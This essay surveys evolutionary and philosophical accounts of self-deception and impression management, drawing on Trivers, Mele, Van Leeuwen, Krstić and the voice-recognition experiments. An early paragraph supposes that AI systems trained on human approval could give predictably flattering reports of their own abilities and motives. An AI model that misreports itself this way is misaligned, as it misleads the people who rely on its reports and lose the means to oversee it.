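# Self-Deception and Impression Management as Evolved Functions of the Self-Model

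## What does it mean to say that a self-model was selected to make a good impression?

Self-deception means coming to hold a favoured false belief through one's own biased handling of the evidence. Impression management means controlling what other people believe about oneself, knowingly or not. Several evolutionary theories connect the two by proposing that people have a favourably biased view of themselves because it helped their ancestors persuade others, defend a reputation and win status. In the best-known version, *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011), von Hippel and Trivers argue that people deceive themselves so that they can deceive others more effectively.

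A self-model is a system's representation of its own traits, states, motives and abilities, which it uses to guide and describe itself. These two uses can conflict. A woman consults her self-model when she decides whether she could manage a more senior post, and again when she tells an interviewer why she deserves it. An error that helps her in the interview may have misled her when she decided to apply.

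The question also applies to AI systems, because developers train many of them partly on human approval, which makes the kinds of answer people rate highly more likely. If an audience's approval alone can make a self-model more flattering, such a system's reports about its own abilities and motives could be wrong in a predictable direction, and anyone relying on those reports would need another way to check them.

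### A worker who rates himself too highly

Every year the twenty members of an insurance firm's claims department rate their own work before their manager does. One of them ranks fifteenth in cases closed, and his cases come back with errors more often than most of his colleagues' do. He sincerely rates himself among the best three and would tell his wife the same.

His error is an extreme version of a common one. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (2009), a meta-analysis that pooled 128 samples from earlier studies, found a correlation of only 0.22 between workers' ratings of themselves and their supervisors' ratings of them. In Western samples, the self-ratings were higher by about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread.

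The worker would be lying if he knew he ranked lower and wrote "top three" to get a raise. A liar's self-model can be accurate because only his report has to be false.

Impression management includes much more than lying. The worker might arrive before the manager does, mention the one large client he handled well, and leave out the returned cases. Everything he conveys may be true, and he may not notice that he is managing an impression. Lying about his ranking would serve the same purpose, and if the evolutionary theories are right, sincerely believing in the wrong ranking would too.

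Self-enhancement means rating oneself more highly than a stated standard warrants, whether or not the person is sincere and whatever the cause. The worker plainly self-enhances if the standard is the number of cases he closed. But if the standard is his manager's opinion, a manager who dislikes him could produce the same gap without any error on his part. Overconfidence, a closely related term, means overestimating one's performance or rank, and it fits the worker too.

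Self-deception requires a false belief that came about in a particular way. The worker remembers two letters of thanks, blames the returned cases on a badly designed form and never opens the monthly ranking in his inbox. In *Real Self-Deception*, Mele (1998) lists four conditions that are together sufficient: the belief is false, a motive biased how the person treated the relevant data, this biased treatment caused the belief, and the data he had better supported the opposite view. Seeking, weighing or recalling evidence in ways that favour a wanted conclusion is called motivated reasoning. A new recruit who has never seen a ranking and guesses too high is merely mistaken. In *The Spandrels of Self-Deception*, Van Leeuwen offers a test using the example of a deceived husband, who would draw the right conclusion at once if the same evidence concerned another man's wife. Our worker would likewise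 place a colleague with identical numbers in the bottom half.

Researchers cannot infer a motive from one person's mistake, so they compare people who have the same evidence but different stakes. In an experiment that Mele describes, the psychologist Ziva Kunda had 161 students read an article claiming that caffeine promotes a breast disease in women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the claim less convincing than women who consumed little. Men, whom the article did not threaten, showed no such pattern. In a study where the reported hazard was mild, the difference among the women disappeared. The women could have responded this way without setting out to fool themselves.

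Whether self-deception also requires an intention to deceive, or a true belief hidden beneath the false one, is still disputed, and the dispute generates some famous paradoxes. The choice of definition matters for the evolutionary question as well. *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, a 2025 philosophy paper, counts behaviour as self-deception only if its function is to mislead and it helps to mislead the person himself. Calling the claims worker self-deceived in that sense already assumes that his bias serves to mislead, which is very close to what evolutionary theorists are trying to establish. A definition in terms of biased handling of evidence is therefore a safer starting point.

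### Present triggers and evolutionary causes

Someone who asks why the worker overrates himself may want to know what triggers the bias now. Perhaps his appraisal is next week, a returned case upset him, or he simply enjoys thinking well of himself. Or they may want to know why human beings have minds that respond to such things by bending the evidence. Biologists call the first kind of explanation proximate and the second ultimate. Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011), in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, define proximate explanations as accounts of how a behaviour works and ultimate ones as accounts of why it exists, and they complain that some writers on human evolution have confused the two. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, would drop "ultimate cause" altogether, because biologists use it both for a trait's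 history and for its adaptive function. "Present trigger" and "evolutionary cause" are plainer terms, but "evolutionary cause" can still mean either how a trait arose or what it is good for, and these can have different answers.

"He does it because it feels good" and "he does it because ancestors who did it won more allies" are compatible explanations. The good feeling could be the means by which an evolved bias works, much as the pleasure of sweetness gets people to eat sugar without thinking about calories. But the feeling alone cannot explain why the bias evolved. Trivers made this point in an interview with Cook, in *The Hidden Logic of Deception*, where he said that a "positive" effect, for natural selection, is an increase in survival or reproduction. The worker also need not wish to impress anyone at the time, since a bias that evolved to win people over might operate while he drives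 home alone.

An adaptation is a trait that exists because its effect raised the reproductive success of ancestors who had it, while a by-product exists because it came along with something else that selection favoured. Van Leeuwen thinks self-deception is a by-product and compares it to a spandrel, an image he takes from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. Spandrels are the tapering triangular surfaces that form between rounded arches when a builder sets a dome on them, whether or not anyone wanted them. The worker's bias could have come about in this way, since nobody can attend to everything, and a creature that attends selectively and has strong wishes will sometimes look away from bad news. Van Leeuwen grants, sceptically, that self-deception could have begun as a by-product whose benefits then prevented selection from removing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's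 *Self-Deception* (2006) likewise allows that the capacity may have lasted because of its fitness value, whatever its origin.

Social selection is selection through other agents' choices of whom to trust, help, mate with, follow or punish. In partner choice, one form of social selection, individuals choose cooperators and drop unreliable partners. The manager who promotes the worker is making such a choice, but these choices lead to evolution only if they affect how many descendants people leave and children inherit the tendency to overrate themselves. Social selection also need not favour overrating oneself, since people who drop unreliable partners might well drop the worker.

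### Five claims of rising strength

To say that people evolved to see themselves favourably because it makes a good impression is to assert several things at once. They are easier to assess apart:

1. People's beliefs about themselves are biased in their favour.
2. The bias grows when there is an audience to win.
3. The bias wins the audience, and the gain exceeds the costs.
4. Natural selection kept the bias for that reason.
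5. Self-representation itself evolved largely for this purpose.

Van Leeuwen responds similarly to research by the psychologist Shelley Taylor, who found that people in good spirits tend to hold inflated beliefs about themselves. He accepts the correlation but doubts that the inflated beliefs cause the good spirits, and suspects that the good spirits cause the beliefs. He also finds no argument for the further claim that natural selection favoured the beliefs because they cheer people up.

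To show that people's self-assessments are biased, researchers need an outside standard, such as test scores, sales figures or the judgement of people who know them. Surveys that ask people to compare themselves with the average are an easier substitute. Mele cites a survey of a million high-school seniors, of whom 70 per cent thought themselves above average in leadership and 60 per cent put themselves in the top tenth for getting along with others. Most people can be above average on some scales if a few very low scores pull the average down, but 60 per cent cannot be in the top tenth unless they each define getting along differently. Such figures show that many respondents are wrong, but not which ones. Some respondents may also have knowingly shaded their answers, so to measure belief, a researcher can pay people for accuracy or watch what they stake on their self-assessments. Even a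 bias in private belief may have nothing to do with other people, since a worker may simply know far more about his own efforts than about anyone else's.

Testing the claim about audiences requires an experiment. Researchers tell some people, picked at random, that they will have to persuade someone of their ability, and don't tell the others. They give both groups the same evidence about themselves, then measure private beliefs with a reward for accuracy. If the people expecting to persuade someone end up with rosier beliefs, the prospect of an audience caused the difference, because random assignment rules out the possibility that people who seek audiences are vain to begin with. This result wouldn't show whether the audience believes them, since the worker may become more confident before every appraisal without ever convincing his manager.

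A failed experiment of this kind would not refute the evolutionary theories, either. Among people who were rarely alone, a constant bias might have worked as well as one that appeared only in front of an audience. So not every one of the five claims depends on the one before it, and the theory is harder to refute than it would seem from the experiment.

To show that the bias benefits the person who has it, a study must compare how often others hire, trust, follow or lend money to him and to an equally able person who rates himself accurately. Van Leeuwen gives the example of a poor driver who is the only person convinced that he drives well. The bias can also do harm, which matters as much as its success in impressing others. If a promotion is worth 10,000 dollars a year to a worker, and sincere confidence raises his chance of getting it from 20 to 30 per cent, the bias is worth an average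 of 1,000 dollars a year to him. But if it also leads him to skip a training course that would have added 1,500 dollars to his yearly pay, he is on average 500 dollars a year worse off, even though he impressed his manager more than an accurate self-rater would have. Some harms, such as a reputation for empty boasting, take months or years to appear, so a study that stops after the first meeting will tend to overstate the gain.

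A trait's benefits today don't show that natural selection favored it for those benefits. Reading brings people large advantages, but nobody thinks selection produced literacy for that reason, because writing is too recent. For a self-model to have been selected to make a good impression, the tendency must have been inherited and must have affected how many descendants people left, under conditions very unlike those in a modern insurance office. It must also have been favored because of its effect on other people. On the interpersonal account, self-deception helps by changing what others believe and do. On the intrapersonal account, it helps through its effects on the self-deceiver, such as comfort or motivation, and a bias that survived for those reasons could impress others only as a side effect. Van Leeuwen objects that a person who lied well and kept accurate beliefs would have outdone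 the self-deceiver, so a defender of the theory has to explain why such people did not become the norm.

There is no record of how our ancestors rated themselves, so researchers have to work indirectly. They model mathematically when a bias could spread, compare societies, and look for details they would not expect if the bias were a by-product, such as a bias that is strongest on the traits audiences reward. How common the bias is provides only weak evidence, because by-products can be universal too. The answer may also differ between kinds of belief. *Is self-deception an effective non-cooperative strategy?* (2017) argues that Trivers's account covers only a subset of cases.

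The boldest claim is that the self-model as a whole was selected to make a good impression, and even conclusive proof that selection kept a flattering bias would not establish it. A firm may make its accounts look better for investors and still keep accounts mainly to pay its suppliers and stay solvent. Even when no other animal is watching, an animal can use a model of itself to judge whether it can clear a gap or how far it can run before it tires. Evidence for the claim would have to show that self-representation matches the demands of social life more closely than the demands of action. Researchers could test whether people represent the traits on which others judge them in more detail than states that matter only for their own conduct, or whether more social species have richer self-models after controlling for brain size. The claim is easier to defend if it covers only the part of the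 self-model that people can put into words, since people talk mostly to one another.

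## How could believing your own story help you deceive other people?

In 1972, the American evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers was working out why parents and children come into conflict when he had the idea that deceiving yourself might help you deceive others. A parent and a child share only part of their genetic interest, so natural selection can favour parents who raise a child to be more selfless than is good for the child. Such parents might deceive the child about where its interests lie, and deceiving themselves might help them do it. In *Deceit and Self-Deception*, the British edition of his 2011 book *The Folly of Fools*, Trivers recalls that this idea answered a question he had not been able to fit into his other work. He had wondered why selection would give people senses that provide a detailed and mostly accurate view of the world, but also minds that deny, misremember and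 explain away much of what they take in.

Trivers first published his answer in 1976, in one sentence of his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. If deceit is basic to animal communication, he reasoned, selection must favour animals that can spot it. This should in turn favour some self-deception, which keeps certain facts and motives unconscious so that signs of knowing them don't give the deceiver away. According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, few psychologists knew the theory, and most thought self-esteem or motivation explained self-flattery well enough. Trivers was a theorist and did not test the idea until he met the psychologist William von Hippel.

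In *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception* (2000), Trivers described the conscious mind as partly a social front that people maintain to deceive others. He also listed other sources of self-deception, including conflict between the genes a person inherits from each parent and the benefits of a positive outlook. By 2011, when he published both the book and the article with von Hippel, he was calling the deception of others the primary function of self-deception.

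### Why a liar gives himself away

The argument starts with the benefits of deception. Trivers notes that some stick insects have become so thin that they have lost one of their two ovaries or testes, which suggests how much an animal can gain by fooling predators. A new trick is rare at first, and its victims have no defence against it. As it spreads, victims who can see through it leave more descendants, which gives an advantage to deceivers who hide it better.

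People watch closely for lies. Friends can compare a liar's manner with his usual behavior, while strangers have to rely on signs that liars give off in general. Trivers discusses three: nervousness, over-control and cognitive load. Liars have reason to be nervous about the consequences of being caught, and they may also feel guilty. People who worry about looking nervous control themselves so much that they seem rehearsed, or they tense their bodies, which raises the pitch of their voices. Lying also takes mental effort, because a liar has to hold back the truth, invent a story that fits what the listener already knows, tell it convincingly and remember it afterwards.

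Trivers thinks that mental effort gives liars away most often, over-control less often and nervousness hardly at all. Nervousness is a poor clue because innocent suspects get nervous too and experienced liars have practice in hiding it. People blink more when they are nervous and less when they are thinking hard, and he cites studies in which liars blinked less. He also recalls suspecting that a young man had come to his property in Jamaica to rob him. The man, whose real name was Omar Clarke, said "Steve" at once when asked his name but paused before giving the surname "Jones".

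Slow answers can be a sign of lying, but flat denials and well-rehearsed lies tend to come out faster than true answers. Someone with one short denial to make, and time to practise it, would therefore gain little from believing it.

According to Trivers, people telling harder lies have no good way to hide their nervousness. Suppressing it raises the pitch of the voice, and trying to keep the pitch down may raise it further. A person who believes his story doesn't have to suppress anything or make anything up. Suppose the manager in the claims department asks the worker who ranks fifteenth where he would place himself. If he knew his rank, he would have to think of a better answer and make it sound natural. Since he believes he is among the best three, he says so. He may still be nervous because his pay is at stake, but honest colleagues would be nervous too.

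How far this helps him depends on how often listeners catch lies in the first place, which researchers have tested separately.

A liar can also come to believe his story within a single lifetime. Michael Shermer, in Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves*, suggests that many psychics and cult leaders start out knowing that they cheat a little, and that their followers' approval gradually convinces them that their powers are real. Learning from reward is enough to explain this change, so a sincere psychic is not evidence that selection favoured self-deception. Trivers makes the further claim that selection made human minds prone to this kind of change because believing the story helps a person deceive others.

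### Effort, punishment and confidence

Von Hippel and Trivers claim that self-deception also spares the deceiver the mental effort of lying and can reduce his punishment if others find him out. Saving this effort helps even if nobody is looking for signs of strain, since a liar occupied with his story will do worse at anything else he is doing.

Trivers uses himself as an example. He writes that for at least forty years he had been pocketing other people's pens, matches and lighters without noticing, often while talking to the owner. He thinks being unaware let him steal without disturbing the conversation, and would let him be sincerely surprised if anyone challenged him. When he saw a good pen in an empty office, he noticed his hand moving towards it and told himself that this would be stealing. These cases fit the theory, since he was unaware only when there was someone to fool. But he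 also pocketed his own chalk during lectures, and once walked off with all of a Jamaican school principal's keys, which were no use to him. Absent-mindedness would explain his taking the keys at least as well.

Believing your own story can soften the punishment if the story proves false, because people tend to be angrier at a lie than at an error. Trivers points to evidence that animals also often respond with aggression when they detect deception. A self-deceiver can sincerely say he never meant to mislead anyone, but this helps only if others believe him and care about the difference. A manager who promotes the worker and then has to redo his cases may be annoyed whether the worker lied or was mistaken.

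Von Hippel and Trivers extend the theory from particular lies to self-enhancement in general, arguing that people who sincerely overrate themselves can show more confidence than is warranted and gain socially from it. Kurzban (2012), reviewing *The Folly of Fools*, calls the process "belief copying" because my false belief about myself gives rise to your false belief about me. When two animals compete for food, each judges the other's size and confidence. Trivers argues that size is hard to fake because the opponent can see it, while confidence is easier to fake, and easier still for an animal that really expects to win. He concludes that self-deception is probably older than language, but he is reasoning here about what selection could favour and offers no measurement of what the animals believe.

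Belief copying should work best on people who can't easily check. A manager with no time to read the monthly ranking may take a worker's certainty as a sign of ability. Trivers describes an experiment with 107 stockbrokers, who watched a line move up and down a screen like a share index. The experimenters told them that clicking a mouse might affect the line, but the mouse was not connected to anything. Brokers who thought they had more control over the line earned less and got worse evaluations from their superiors. Trivers notes that superiors can measure a broker's success directly, so they are hard to fool. Doing badly may also have made some brokers exaggerate their control, but Trivers thinks this unlikely because people usually disown their failures.

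Trivers also expects self-inflation to stop where it ceases to be believable. In another experiment he describes, researchers used a computer to blend photographs of people with attractive or unattractive faces. People chose the best likeness from versions of themselves that ranged from 50 per cent more attractive to 50 per cent less, and they picked the one that was 20 per cent more attractive. They also found that version among eleven strangers' faces faster than they found their real face, in 1.86 seconds against 2.08. Trivers sees this as a sign of a limit, since he thinks 30 per cent would be implausible and 10 per cent would waste some of the advantage. But the researchers measured what people could believe about their own faces, which may have nothing to do with what strangers would accept.

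In the 2000 paper, Trivers also applies the theory to biased views of one's relationships, as when a husband and wife each see themselves as the long-suffering altruist in the marriage. He includes false accounts of one's own motives too, which people can offer if anyone objects. Kurzban thinks the book applies the theory too widely. For example, Trivers counts young children's preference for playing with members of their own group as self-deception, but Kurzban cannot see what truth the children are hiding from themselves or whom they are fooling.

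### When self-deception beats lying

A calculation with invented numbers, not taken from a published model, illustrates how the gains and losses combine. Trivers (2010), in a chapter also titled *Deceit and Self-Deception*, suggested building a formal model from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can reject the split and leave both with nothing. Players in his version could deceive and detect deception, and each would have a numerical value. Others have since published formal evolutionary models of self-deception.

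Let G be the gain from a successful deception and L the loss if others catch the deceiver. Listeners disbelieve a knowing liar with probability p and a self-deceiver with probability q. The self-deceiver also pays E, the cost of acting on a false belief. On average:

- the liar gets (1 − p)G − pL;
- the self-deceiver gets (1 − q)G − qL − E.

Subtracting the liar's payoff from the self-deceiver's shows that self-deception beats lying when

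(p − q)(G + L) > E.

G and L appear together because whenever sincerity turns a failure into a success, the deceiver both wins G and avoids losing L.

Suppose a successful deception gains G = 10, a detected one loses L = 5, and the chance of detection is p = 0.6 for a liar and q = 0.5 for a self-deceiver. The liar averages 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1. The self-deceiver averages 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, minus E, the loss from acting on the false belief. Self-deception is therefore better when E is below 1.5. If E is 1, the self-deceiver ends up with 1.5 and does better than the liar, and if E is 2, he ends up with 0.5 and does worse.

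Higher stakes favour the self-deceiver. The advantage shrinks when the liar is more skilful, like the one in Van Leeuwen's objection, and disappears when both are equally likely to be caught. Self-deception also has little to offer where people rarely catch liars, because there is little risk for it to remove.

The savings in effort and punishment can rescue it there. Suppose lying costs C in mental effort and a self-deceiver who fails loses only M, which is less than L. Self-deception then beats lying when

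(p − q)(G + L) + q(L − M) + C > E.

With M = 3 and C = 0.5, the left side rises from 1.5 to 3. It is still 1.7 even if listeners disbelieve liars and self-deceivers equally often (p = q = 0.6). So if these savings are real, evidence that people are bad at spotting lies would weaken the theory without refuting it.

Self-deception must also do better than honesty. Suppose the worker could tell his manager that he is struggling, ask for training, and gain 2 on average by doing so. In the first example, where E is 1, the self-deceiver gains 1.5, which is more than the liar's 1 but less than the honest worker's 2. Self-deception would be better than both only if E were below 0.5.

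The point is stronger if listeners are sharper and disbelieve the liar 90 per cent of the time and the self-deceiver 80 per cent. The difference is still 0.1, so the left side of the original inequality is still 1.5. But the liar now averages −3.5, and the self-deceiver averages −2 even if his false belief does him no harm. Both do worse than someone who keeps quiet and gets nothing.

E, which covers losses like the skipped training course, is the hardest to estimate. Kurzban argues that a false belief can distort any decision that depends on it, and that a better-designed mind would keep the true belief and adjust the motivation. A person could know that his chances are poor and still try if the prize is large enough.

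One of Trivers's own examples shows how much harm self-deception can do. He and Huey Newton, the Black Panther leader, analysed the 1982 crash of Air Florida Flight 90. During take-off, while the crew could still have stopped safely, the co-pilot repeatedly pointed out instrument readings that looked wrong. The pilot spoke once, to explain them away. Trivers suggests that the pilot's casual approach to reality may have served him well in many smaller situations. Kurzban accepts that the pilot was too optimistic but doubts that he was deceiving himself. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who objects that Trivers's explanation fails without an "external audience in the loop", and the pilot had little reason to persuade anyone that the wings were free of ice.

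Kurzban also suggests a possible defense of Trivers's theory, that a readiness to adopt persuasive false beliefs may have helped our ancestors and yet be harmful in a cockpit. This is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody can measure what E was for our ancestors. Trivers adds that other people tend to suffer a disproportionate share of the harm from someone's self-deception. E counts only the harm to the self-deceiver, so a bias can benefit a pilot and still be disastrous for his passengers.

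### What comfort does not explain

Trivers sees a little truth in the idea that people flatter themselves for comfort. But he asks why selection would regulate happiness through something as harmful as false belief, even if happier people survive and reproduce better. Selection could have made people more cheerful without making them wrong. His theory also makes several predictions that the comfort explanation does not.

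If self-deception evolved to help us deceive others, it should depend on having other people to fool. Trivers wrote in 2000 that the prospects for self-deception in a solitary animal are "difficult, if not hopeless". If its purpose were only comfort, it should appeal just as much to someone with nobody to impress. Psychologists have since tested this prediction in experiments.

If self-deception helps people deceive others, it should be strongest about qualities that others value and find hard to check. Trivers uses the psychologist Anthony Greenwald's word "beneffective" for the image people try to give of themselves, as someone who does good to others and does it well. He expects people to be especially biased about their own morality, because it matters so much to how others value them. If people deceived themselves only for comfort, they should flatter themselves just as much about qualities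 that matter only to them.

The inequality also predicts that self-deception should be more common where a failed lie would have serious consequences and listeners are good at catching liars. Close acquaintance has mixed effects, because people who know a liar well can tell from his manner that he is lying, but they also know the facts and can reject a falsehood he sincerely believes. Trivers reports that the only person he remembers catching him pocketing a pen was his brother, who was a year younger and grew up with him almost as a twin.

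On Trivers's main account, self-deception helps people deceive others, so its success should show in what other people believe and do. A worker who cheers himself up without convincing anyone has gained nothing on this account, though he has gained something if self-deception serves to comfort. Trivers doesn't always keep to his main account. Kurzban points out that in the discussion of courtship in Trivers's book, a man who wrongly thinks a woman is interested in him succeeds more often because he keeps trying, not because his false belief persuades her.

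Finally, some self-deception should be unpleasant. If looking weak, needy or harmless brings help or avoids a fight, people should sometimes sincerely underrate themselves, and Trivers says that humans and other animals occasionally use this strategy. He recounts the case of a thirty-year-old patient of the therapist Dori LeCroy, whose alcoholic mother had abused her as a child. She remembered the abuse but insisted that her mother was a beautiful person, showed no anger and had a low opinion of herself. LeCroy speculated that this view had helped her act devoted as a child and so win some care from her mother. Thinking badly of herself probably did not comfort her, though it may have been less frightening than believing that the person she depended on was cruel.

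## How can one person be both the deceiver and the deceived?

On Trivers's theory, LeCroy's patient fooled herself and so became better at fooling her mother. But a deceiver normally knows something that the victim does not, and here one person was both deceiver and victim. Some philosophers have concluded that self-deception in this sense is impossible. If they are right, natural selection cannot have favoured it, and the evolutionary theory must be about a different phenomenon with the same name.

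### Two paradoxes

Mele traces the difficulty to two assumptions that many theorists make about the word "deceive". One is that to deceive you into believing a statement, I must know, or at least correctly believe, that it is false, and cause you to believe it. To deceive myself, I would then have to believe the statement is false and also come to believe it is true. Some philosophers infer that I must at some point hold both beliefs at once, which they think the nature of belief rules out. Mele calls this the static puzzle. For him, believing a statement means believing it to a degree above one half. If those degrees are probabilities, anyone who believes both a statement and its denial has probabilities that add up to more than one. This is incoherent, but people are sometimes incoherent, so it takes a further argument to show that nobody could be in this state.

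The other assumption is that deception is intentional by definition. Philosophers often hold that people know what they are doing when they act intentionally, so a self-deceiver would know that he was trying to make himself believe a falsehood. This knowledge should ruin the attempt, much as a card player cannot bluff an opponent who can see his hand. Mele calls this the dynamic puzzle.

A person can intentionally mislead himself without holding contradictory beliefs. In *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, the philosopher Vladimir Krstić discusses someone who writes down the wrong time for a boring meeting so that he will miss it. He later trusts the note and misses the meeting, but by then he has forgotten the right time, so he never holds both beliefs at once. Krstić and others set such cases aside because philosophers are interested in people who mislead their present selves rather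 than their future selves.

Mele's example of Sid is closer to what they have in mind. Sid often studies with Roz, a college classmate, and wants her to love him. She refuses to date him and reminds him that she has a steady boyfriend. Sid takes her refusals as evidence that she loves him, concluding that she is playing hard to get so that he will keep pursuing her and prove that his love matches hers. If both assumptions about deception are correct, Sid must know that Roz doesn't love him and must have set out to convince himself that she does.

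### Dividing Sid in two

Some philosophers accept this description of Sid and explain it by dividing his mind. Donald Davidson, the best-known of them, gave the example of Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and has a discouraging instructor. Carlos can't bear the thought of failing, so he looks for reasons to be hopeful, such as knowing the examiner, and deliberately builds up his belief that he will pass. Krstić places Davidson among the theorists who suppose one partly independent region of the mind can mislead another.

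On this view, one part of Sid knows that Roz is not interested and slants the information that reaches the rest of him. Both puzzles disappear, because no single part holds both beliefs or is fooled by its own plan. Krstić objects that Sid no longer deceives himself, since one part of him deceives another. Kurzban, who thinks the mind consists of many specialised systems, would willingly give up the idea of a single self. But the deceiving part needs its own beliefs, wish and strategy, and Sid's behaviour gives no independent evidence that this part exists. Krstić compares such hidden deceivers to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released.

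### Bias without a plan

Mele rejects both assumptions. He once mistakenly told his son that the son's keys were on his desk. In one ordinary sense he deceived his son, though he believed what he said and did not intend to mislead him. The meaning of "deceive" therefore doesn't settle whether self-deceivers know the truth and plan to escape it, which depends on how their minds work. Mele compares this question to the dispute over whether addiction is a disease, since there would still be addicts if it turned out not to be one.

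Mele's explanation starts with errors that need no motive. People notice and remember vivid information better than dull information. They wrongly think that far more English words begin with "r" than have it as their third letter, because words are easier to search for by their first letter. When they test a hypothesis, they look more for cases that fit it than for cases that don't. Mele argues that a wish can set off the same processes. Because Sid wants Roz to love him, an evening of studying together may stand out in his memory, and he may think she is playing hard to get when nobody else would. Once he has the idea, he looks for signs that fit it, such as a refusal. He can deceive himself this way without ever knowing the truth or planning to avoid it.

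Mele also draws on a psychological account in which people testing a hypothesis guard most carefully against the error that would be worst for them. Suppose Sid would find it worse to give up on a woman who loves him than to pursue one who doesn't. He will then need little evidence to accept that she loves him and much more to accept that she doesn't. Kurzban's earlier objection applies here too, since Sid could keep pursuing her while knowing that he would probably fail.

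Krstić thinks Mele has described a mistake rather than self-deception. If I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia and tell you so, I mislead you but do not deceive you. Krstić argues that Sid's case is similar, because Sid reasons badly and takes the result to be true. Sid's wish explains why he believes that Roz loves him, but it does not explain why the belief is false. If Roz really had been playing hard to get, the same reasoning would have led him to the truth.

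Sid still differs from someone who is wrong about Australia because his errors all favor what he wants, and he would probably understand Roz's refusals at once if she had given them to another student. Mele can say that this pattern is what people mean by self-deception, but Krstić can answer that it still consists of mistakes.

### A function instead of an intention

Krstić's own solution is that deception does not require an intention to deceive. Certain female fireflies copy the mating flash of another species and eat the males it attracts. The female need not understand why food arrives when she flashes. Krstić argues that her signal is deceptive because its function is to mislead the males. People can deceive in the same way. Women in Renaissance Venice widened their pupils with an extract of belladonna, a poisonous plant, because it made them prettier. He claims that it worked by giving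 a false impression of sexual interest, though the women could not have known that this was why it worked.

For self-deception, he adds that a desire, an emotion, an interest or an unconscious strategy must prompt the behaviour. Sid's desire leads him to explain away the refusals, which has the function of misleading and does mislead him. Sid doesn't need to know this function, so he needs no secret plan or hidden true belief.

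Krstić's account depends on its claim about function. For him, a thing's function is whatever natural selection, or some comparable process, recently selected it for, and he regards it as fairly uncontroversial that rationalisations are designed to mislead. But if Van Leeuwen is right that self-deception is a by-product, Sid's rationalising has no such function, and on Krstić's definition Sid does not deceive himself. Whether Sid is a self-deceiver would then depend on a history of selection that nobody has traced. Krstić separates defining self-deception from identifying it, and admits that identifying it can be hard. For example, a man who ignores signs that his wife doesn't love him may only be avoiding an unpleasant sight.

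Krstić's definition also differs from Trivers's theory in that self-deceivers need not gain anything and self-deception need not be adaptive (Krstić, 2025, *Deception and Self-Deception*). One of his examples is parents who persuade themselves that they are to blame for their child's death from leukaemia. He thinks harmful tendencies can persist because selection has not yet removed them or because society makes up for the damage.

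### Truths that stay out of reach

Von Hippel and Trivers argue that one person can be both because mental processes that normally work together can separate, which is called dissociation. They name three pairs that can separate: conscious and unconscious memories, conscious and unconscious attitudes, and controlled and automatic processes. Controlled processes take attention and effort, while automatic ones do not.

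Sid could fit each of them. He might retell his conversations with Roz so hopefully that he can no longer recall her exact words, though a trace of them still makes him hesitate before he asks her out again. He might say he feels sure of her while a quick test of his associations gives a more pessimistic result. Or he might argue carefully that she loves him, yet automatically tense up when her boyfriend walks in. Psychologists don't need to imagine a second Sid who deliberately deceives the first, because memories and habits can influence people without any plan.

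Dissociations explain how a mind could hold accurate and inaccurate information at once, but not why the flattering version becomes the conscious one. That would take a biased process like the one Mele describes, or some other cause. For von Hippel and Trivers, the ultimate cause is natural selection, so no part of the mind has to plan the deception, just as no firefly had to invent its false flash.

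A gap between what people say about themselves and what a quick test shows is also weak evidence that they are hiding the truth from themselves. Psychologists have measured self-esteem by asking people directly and by using implicit tests, which infer it from responses such as how quickly someone links "me" with pleasant words. People who scored high when asked but low on the implicit test admitted to presenting themselves too favourably. When researchers urged participants neither to overstate nor to understate, the two measures were related. So some people who seemed to be deceiving themselves about their low self-esteem were knowingly managing the impression they gave.

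### Hearing your own voice

In *Self-deception: A concept in search of a phenomenon*, Gur and Sackeim (1979) made the classic attempt to show that a person can hold two contradictory beliefs at once. Under their four conditions, a self-deceiver holds two contradictory beliefs, holds them at the same time, is unaware of one, and has a motive for being unaware of it.

Gur and Sackeim used recorded voices because many people dislike hearing themselves on tape. Sixty undergraduates listened to recordings of themselves and others and said whose voice they heard, while the researchers measured the skin's electrical response, which changes with arousal. When students named the wrong speaker, their bodies often reacted as if they had recognised the right one, and other measures suggested that they did not know they were wrong. In a second experiment, with another sixty students, the researchers first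 arranged for some to succeed at a task and others to fail. Those who had failed were more likely to miss their own voice, while those who had succeeded made more mistakes about other people's voices. Gur and Sackeim concluded that some of these errors were self-deception.

Gibbins and Douglas (1985), in *Voice recognition and self-deception*, repeated the comparison with a target voice that was not the listener's own. Spoken answers and skin responses disagreed in almost the same way. Few listeners have a reason to hide from themselves that they are hearing somebody else, so the mismatch alone cannot show self-deception. Sackeim and Gur replied that their case also rested on the studies that varied people's motives, but Gibbins and Douglas offered other explanations for those studies' results.

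One such explanation is that people change how much evidence they need before saying "that's me". They may need more after a failure and less after a success. They would then miss their own voice more often after failing and claim a stranger's more often after succeeding, as the students did, without any hidden belief. Skin responses are also a poor measure of belief, because a voice that feels familiar can make listeners sweat slightly before they have decided whose it is. The experiment shows that people can react to something they fail to report, which is far from holding two full beliefs.

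### Is bias enough?

Much of the evidence for the evolutionary theory concerns people who seek or weigh information unevenly, and several critics doubt that this counts as self-deception. The psychologist Albert Bandura raised the static puzzle against von Hippel and Trivers, objecting that people cannot deceive themselves into believing something while knowing it is false. In *Self-deception: A paradox revisited* (2011), he accepts that people who keep themselves uninformed about unwelcome facts deceive themselves, but he calls selective distortion "self-bias". By this standard, the claims worker would deceive himself by never opening the monthly ranking, but would only be biased in blaming his returned cases on a badly designed form. Sid, who hears every refusal and misreads it, would also only be biased.

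Pinker defines self-deception more strictly. He holds that it involves two representations, one accurate and one inaccurate, so a person who has only the inaccurate one is mistaken rather than self-deceived. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier instead questions the purpose of the biases, suggesting that they are by-products of, among other things, a general tendency to self-enhance and the way reasoning favours what a person already thinks.

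Von Hippel and Trivers reply that self-deception doesn't require a hidden true belief. If I can deceive you by keeping a fact from you, I can also deceive myself by avoiding it. In some experiments on information search, people stop looking as soon as the news is good, which requires at most a suspicion that bad news might follow. The worker may think it fairly likely that the ranking would disappoint him and still, in Mele's sense, believe he is among the best three.

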